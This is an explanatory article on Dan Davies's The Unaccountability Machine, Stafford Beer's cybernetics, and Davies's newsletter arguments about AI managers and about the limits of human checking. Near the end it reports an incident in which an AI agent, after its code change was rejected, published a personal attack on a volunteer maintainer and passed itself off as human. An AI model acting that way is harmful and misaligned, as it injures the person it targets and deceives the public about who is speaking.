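No manager can keep up with everything that happens in a large company, so managers delegate and reduce what reaches them to summaries, budgets and rules. Debt also reduces the information managers deal with. Davies told Salon that a heavily indebted company can reduce everything it needs to know to "Can we service the debt?" This makes the managers' job easier, but they lose any information that does not affect the next payment.

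Beer divided an organisation into five systems, all of which it needs if it is to survive. *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies* (2024), a detailed summary by a former chief of staff at Google, explains what each of them does. Davies illustrates them with an Elton John cover band, as the economist Brad DeLong recounts in Project Syndicate:

1. Operations do the actual work. In the band, these are the musicians.
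2. Regulation stops the operations from getting in each other's way, for example by scheduling shared equipment. The conductor does this.
3. Optimisation manages people and money in the present. This is the tour manager's job.
4. Intelligence looks outside the organisation and prepares for the future, like the band's artistic director.
5. Identity settles conflicts between present and future needs by deciding what the organisation is for. In a tribute act, that role belongs to Elton John.

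A company struggling to pay its debts concentrates on System 3 and neglects Systems 4 and 5. Davies compares such a company to a "decerebrate" cat, in which a surgeon has cut a vital connection in the brain. The cat can still walk, eat and perhaps groom itself, but it cannot respond purposefully to change. Such a company can do well for years if nothing much happens, and Davies thinks many did in the calm decades before 2007. In his view, the 2008 crisis came when the economy had grown too complex for the decision-making capacity that companies and governments had left.

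The theory is difficult to test. Davies admitted to McKenzie that nobody can measure the variety of a company or a country, so he can say only that one unimaginably large number has to be bigger than another. He argued that you can tell when it wasn't because the system blows up. That may help explain a disaster afterwards, but it gives little warning beforehand.

McKenzie raised a different objection in his notes to the interview. During the Second World War the United States delivered ammunition to small islands all over the Pacific, yet in the Covid pandemic it lost track of its vaccines. Distributing vaccines was not unprecedentedly complex, so complexity alone does not explain the failure. Davies could reply that the government had lost some of its ability to manage, but he would then have to show when and how that happened.

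### Remedies and reception

Davies wants companies to borrow less and to stop running themselves solely for shareholders. He draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who regarded profit as a constraint, meaning that a company has to give its investors a reasonable return but can then pursue other aims. Managers could then plan further ahead and would have less reason to ignore whatever does not affect the share price.

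Above all, Davies wants organisations to repair the links that let people reach those who make decisions about them. He does not insist on finding somebody to blame for every failure. At the end of the book he suggests that people might mind the loss of personal responsibility less if they felt that someone was listening. He calls for more "red-handle" signals, which bypass the normal hierarchy when something has become unbearable. At Toyota, for example, any worker can pull a cord to stop the assembly line. Davies has also applied the idea to planning disputes, where he thinks people turn to the courts because they have no other way to make their priorities known.

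*The Unaccountability Machine* made the longlist for the 2024 Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year. Its publisher, Profile Books, quotes the Economist calling it "one of the most useful books of 2024", along with much other praise, though publishers choose the most favourable lines to quote.

Ed Smith reviewed the book favourably in the New Statesman (*The end of accountability*, 2024), calling it "quirky and very intelligent". But he was not convinced that Beer deserved to be its hero, and he wondered whether Davies blamed economics for a broader decline in respect for human judgement. Smith also thought that responsibility mattered more than accountability. As chief selector of the England cricket team, he had felt responsible for the results, although he could hardly be accountable for a match in which he neither batted nor bowled.

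DeLong, writing in Project Syndicate, both praised and criticised the book more strongly. He called it "a wonderful little book" that had defined an important problem, but complained that it offered little of an answer and ended with "typical business-school blather". That is too harsh, because less debt, weaker shareholder control and better channels for complaints are all real proposals, and the first two would upset many powerful people. But Davies does not say how much debt is too much, or how anyone would persuade shareholders to accept less control. He conceded to Salon that it was much easier to diagnose the problem than to say what to do about it.

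His advice on communication is the most practical, since a company can follow it without waiting for the rest of the economy to change. McKenzie once worked for an American office-supplies retailer that gave every employee the chief executive's phone number on their first day and told them that nobody had ever been fired for calling it.

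## The Back of Mind newsletter and his views on AI

Davies writes a newsletter called Back of Mind on Substack. By spring 2026 it had been running for some time. In *stochastic collywobbles* he reminded "long term readers" that a few years earlier he had recommended a book by Gill Kernick about the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. He had praised Kernick for writing sensitively about accountability and disaster, which he was "scared I wouldn't" do, so he was probably still working on *The Unaccountability Machine* then.

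The newsletter builds on the book's ideas. Its series "Beer Tasting Notes" explains the work of Stafford Beer, and Davies uses Beer's cybernetics to think about artificial intelligence. He is mainly interested in whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could do the work of managers.

Davies calls one of Beer's jokes a central text of the blog. In Davies's summary, the joke is that when businesses first got computers, it was as if they had hired Mozart, Einstein and Galileo and set them to memorising the phone book. He thinks companies are doing the same with AI. To judge by the business press, he wrote, the world is about to create a godlike superintelligence "which we will use to send more emails".

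### The ladder of discomfort

That complaint comes from *middle management is what the other guy does*, which Davies had published by September 2025. He listed five jobs that managers might hand over to AI, starting with the one he thought would bother them least.

1. Drawing up a marketing strategy. Davies was fairly sure that many managers already used a language model for this, at least for a first draft.
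2. Deciding whom to hire. Companies were already doing this for very junior posts, and he thought they might get surprisingly far up the hierarchy before people objected.
3. Negotiating with suppliers. He did not think AI agents were ready for this, and he expected many managers to refuse even if they were.
4. Replacing the organisation chart. The AI would assign people to teams according to their abilities and the urgency of the work.
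5. Deciding who reads what. An email program would have no address bar, and the AI would choose who received each message and who learned that the others had seen it.

For the last of these, Davies asked readers to imagine an AI far more advanced than any current chatbot, so that they could not cite its mistakes as a reason to refuse. He still guessed that almost nobody would accept it, and said that this revealed something about "the essence of management". He did not explain the remark, but presumably he meant that much of a manager's power comes from controlling who knows what, and that people do not readily give that control to a machine, however well it works. He was relying on his gut feeling, though, and invited readers with more influence on LinkedIn to try the questions on their own contacts.

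### How much a manager can check

In *the most important number*, Davies considered a more ambitious proposal. Large organisations put layers of managers between the chief executive and the work. Each layer condenses the information going up and adds detail to the instructions going down.

A language model could reduce a huge report to three bullet points for the boss and expand the boss's cryptic remarks into a full policy document. In Beer's terms, it would filter variety in one direction and amplify it in the other. It could also translate, for example by putting an engineer's report into words the finance department understands. If all this worked, a company would need fewer layers, and a very small organisation might take on work that used to require a big one.

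Davies could not decide whether he agreed. He thought a sensible sceptic would avoid a firm opinion on what the technology could do, unless he was happy to risk looking foolish later. He objected to the role these schemes leave for people. In most of them, AI produces the work and a knowledgeable person checks it, which saves money because approving a document is quicker than writing one. But checking is "a much crapper job", as Davies put it, because it takes constant attention and gives the checker little to do. Self-driving cars have the same problem, because people find it very hard to keep watching a system that nearly always works but occasionally requires them to act at once.

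He therefore wanted to know how many words of ordinary business English a manager can check in a day "without their mind wandering and without going mad". He did not offer a figure, but made-up numbers can show why it matters. Suppose a manager can check 100 words a minute and concentrate properly for three hours a day. The daily limit is

100 × 60 × 3 = 18,000 words.

Ten employees who each write 1,500 words a day produce 15,000 between them, and their manager can check it all. If AI lets each of them produce 6,000, the total rises to 60,000. The manager can now check only 30 per cent of it, and the company needs three more managers to check the rest.

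It might prefer to tell the first manager to read faster. Davies compared his question to the work of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who made his name by finding out how many breaks men needed while loading iron. He suggested looking for an answer at newspaper editorial desks or in the compliance departments of investment banks. But he doubted anyone would find a stable figure, because people differ and every company will convince itself that its own staff can beat the limit. Failing judgement is also harder to notice than physical exhaustion, so a manager may go on approving documents for a long time before anybody realises there is a problem.

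In the comments, one reader passed on an emailed suggestion that machines are very good at watching something for hours and raising the alarm when it goes outside its limits. That is true of a temperature or a voltage, but a business report can be wrong without crossing any limit that a machine could measure. Another reader thought that people who only review work would lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. If so, the number would fall over time, and a company could not find it by testing managers who had just stopped writing their own reports.

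### Ashby's machine

Checking is also central to *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, but here Davies treats it as a human strength. The title refers to John Henry, a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill, beat it and died of the effort. Davies wrote the post after meeting Richard O'Rourke at a Cybernetics Society conference. O'Rourke's recent papers had revived a 1956 argument by Ross Ashby. The post mentions the craze for AI pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli, so it dates from spring 2025 or later.

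Ashby, the psychiatrist who formulated the law about variety, had built a machine called the homeostat that could stabilise a fluctuating voltage. He believed that the key to intelligence was discrimination, the ability to tell good from bad. Somebody with this ability does not need to invent the solution to a problem, because they can take possibilities from any source and reject the bad ones until a good one appears. Davies calls this "regulation by veto".

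For example, few people could say offhand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 8,633. But anyone who can do long multiplication can check a suggested pair, so a machine that keeps suggesting pairs will eventually reach 89 × 97. People can therefore build a machine that solves problems they could not solve themselves, as long as they can recognise the answer.

But "eventually" may be a very long time. A plan with ten yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions, and someone judging one a second would get through them in 17 minutes. With thirty decisions there are more than a billion versions, and the same person would need 34 years. The machine therefore has to search efficiently, and whoever judges its suggestions has to be quick and accurate.

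Davies describes the human brain as a powerful "wrongness detection engine" that evolution has refined, with specialised parts for noticing things like symmetry and cheating. It uses surprisingly little energy, and he believes that as an algorithm it is significantly better than anything that runs on silicon. As a problem gets bigger, a better algorithm's advantage grows, until the owner of the worse one cannot make up the difference by buying more computers. He wrote that this would be good news for most people, though not for those who hoped to get rich by replacing them with robots.

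He concluded that people would soon realise that AI needs another leap, at least as fundamental as the invention of neural networks, before it can do some of the things its promoters claim. He was also "now prepared to bet" that the management problems of large organisations, his own subject, would remain intractable, although he expected AI to improve greatly in many other important fields.

The argument depends heavily on his comparison between brains and computers, which he supports with little evidence beyond his own impressions. It is also in some tension with *the most important number*. The brain may be the best available detector of mistakes, but by his own account it gets tired and bored, and a computer doesn't. A somewhat worse detector that works all night could still catch more errors.

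### Evidence on the predictions

Davies based his first conclusion partly on a belief that the industry was "very close to maxed-out" on what it could achieve with more electricity and expensive chips, even at writing computer code. He was wrong about code. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that the best models had reached about an hour on its largely software-based tasks, and that this figure had been doubling about every seven months. Models have kept getting better at programming since then. They are still neural networks, so they have improved without the leap Davies thought they needed.

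Davies is more convincing about discrimination. When researchers ask language models to grade writing, the models tend to rate their own higher, which is poor discrimination in Ashby's sense. But fixing this may not need a fundamental advance, since the models have become so much better at programming without one. The prediction is also loose enough to be hard to prove wrong, because there will probably always be some claim about AI that has not yet come true.

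None of this tests the second conclusion. Managing a large organisation involves decisions whose effects may take years to appear, and nobody can go back and try the alternative. Davies's main argument for the conclusion is in *stochastic collywobbles*, published by the end of May 2026. He was responding to technology executives such as Jack Dorsey and Matthew Prince, who had talked about replacing middle managers with AI.

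Davies argued that running a business is harder than trading shares, and that most people paid to pick shares cannot beat the market. An AI that could manage a company would therefore have to be cleverer than one that could pick shares well, and he thought even picking shares well would take artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task.

Some computer systems do beat the market, but they are not language models. They stick to their rules, whereas people lose their nerve. Suppose an investor buys a share at £10, sees it rise to £15 and then watches it slip to £13. Selling is prudent if the share is on its way to £8, but if it is on its way to £20, selling is what Davies calls "getting the collywobbles". The two decisions look identical at the time, and a stock market proverb supports each. Davies expects a language model to get the collywobbles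 too, because it learned from the writings of people who did.

Developers could train the model on a huge collection of trades labelled good or bad, but it would be simpler to train an ordinary trading system on market data. They do not have that option for management, because there is no equivalent of share prices to learn from, and what works in one company may fail in another. The model would have to learn from human decisions, including the bad ones.

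Developers train language models not only by imitation but also by rewarding correct answers, which works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the result. Davies leaves this out, but it does not make an AI manager viable, because a computer cannot check whether a reorganisation was right in the same way.

A reader found a bigger gap in Davies's argument, which is that a business may sensibly choose a machine that makes the same mistakes as a manager but costs much less. Davies could be right that management problems will stay unsolved and still be wrong that managers will keep their jobs. Successful job cuts might not change his mind, however. He wrote that a company that could replace its managers with AI might simply be admitting that its business was easy, uncompetitive and overstaffed.

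### Accountability sinks and AI agents

Some researchers have used Davies's older idea of the "accountability sink" to explain what happens when AI makes decisions that nobody will answer for. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) credits him with the term and uses it in a framework of 20 conditions that can make it impossible to hold anyone accountable for an AI system. The conditions were drawn from 15 academic papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals. One condition, "synchronic overload", occurs when a system works too fast, or on too large a scale, for people to supervise it, which closely resembles Davies's worry about checking.

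The researchers tested the framework on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular charting tool for the Python programming language. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent had its own blog and social media account and passed itself off as a human programmer. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it.

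Nguyen and colleagues define an accountability sink as a system designed to absorb blame, a narrower definition than Davies's. Davies cares most about whether a complaint can reach someone with the power to change things. The matplotlib case fits both definitions, and in one respect it is worse than Davies's airline example, in which the passenger at least had a gate attendant to complain to.

The researchers argue that no amount of effort can produce accountability under such an arrangement, partly because nobody can fine or imprison an AI agent, but they accept that people can change it. For example, a rule that every agent must carry its operator's contact details would have given the volunteer the kind of link that Davies wants organisations to repair. Without one, many onlookers treated the agent as a party to the dispute, and the volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online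 comments he saw took its side.
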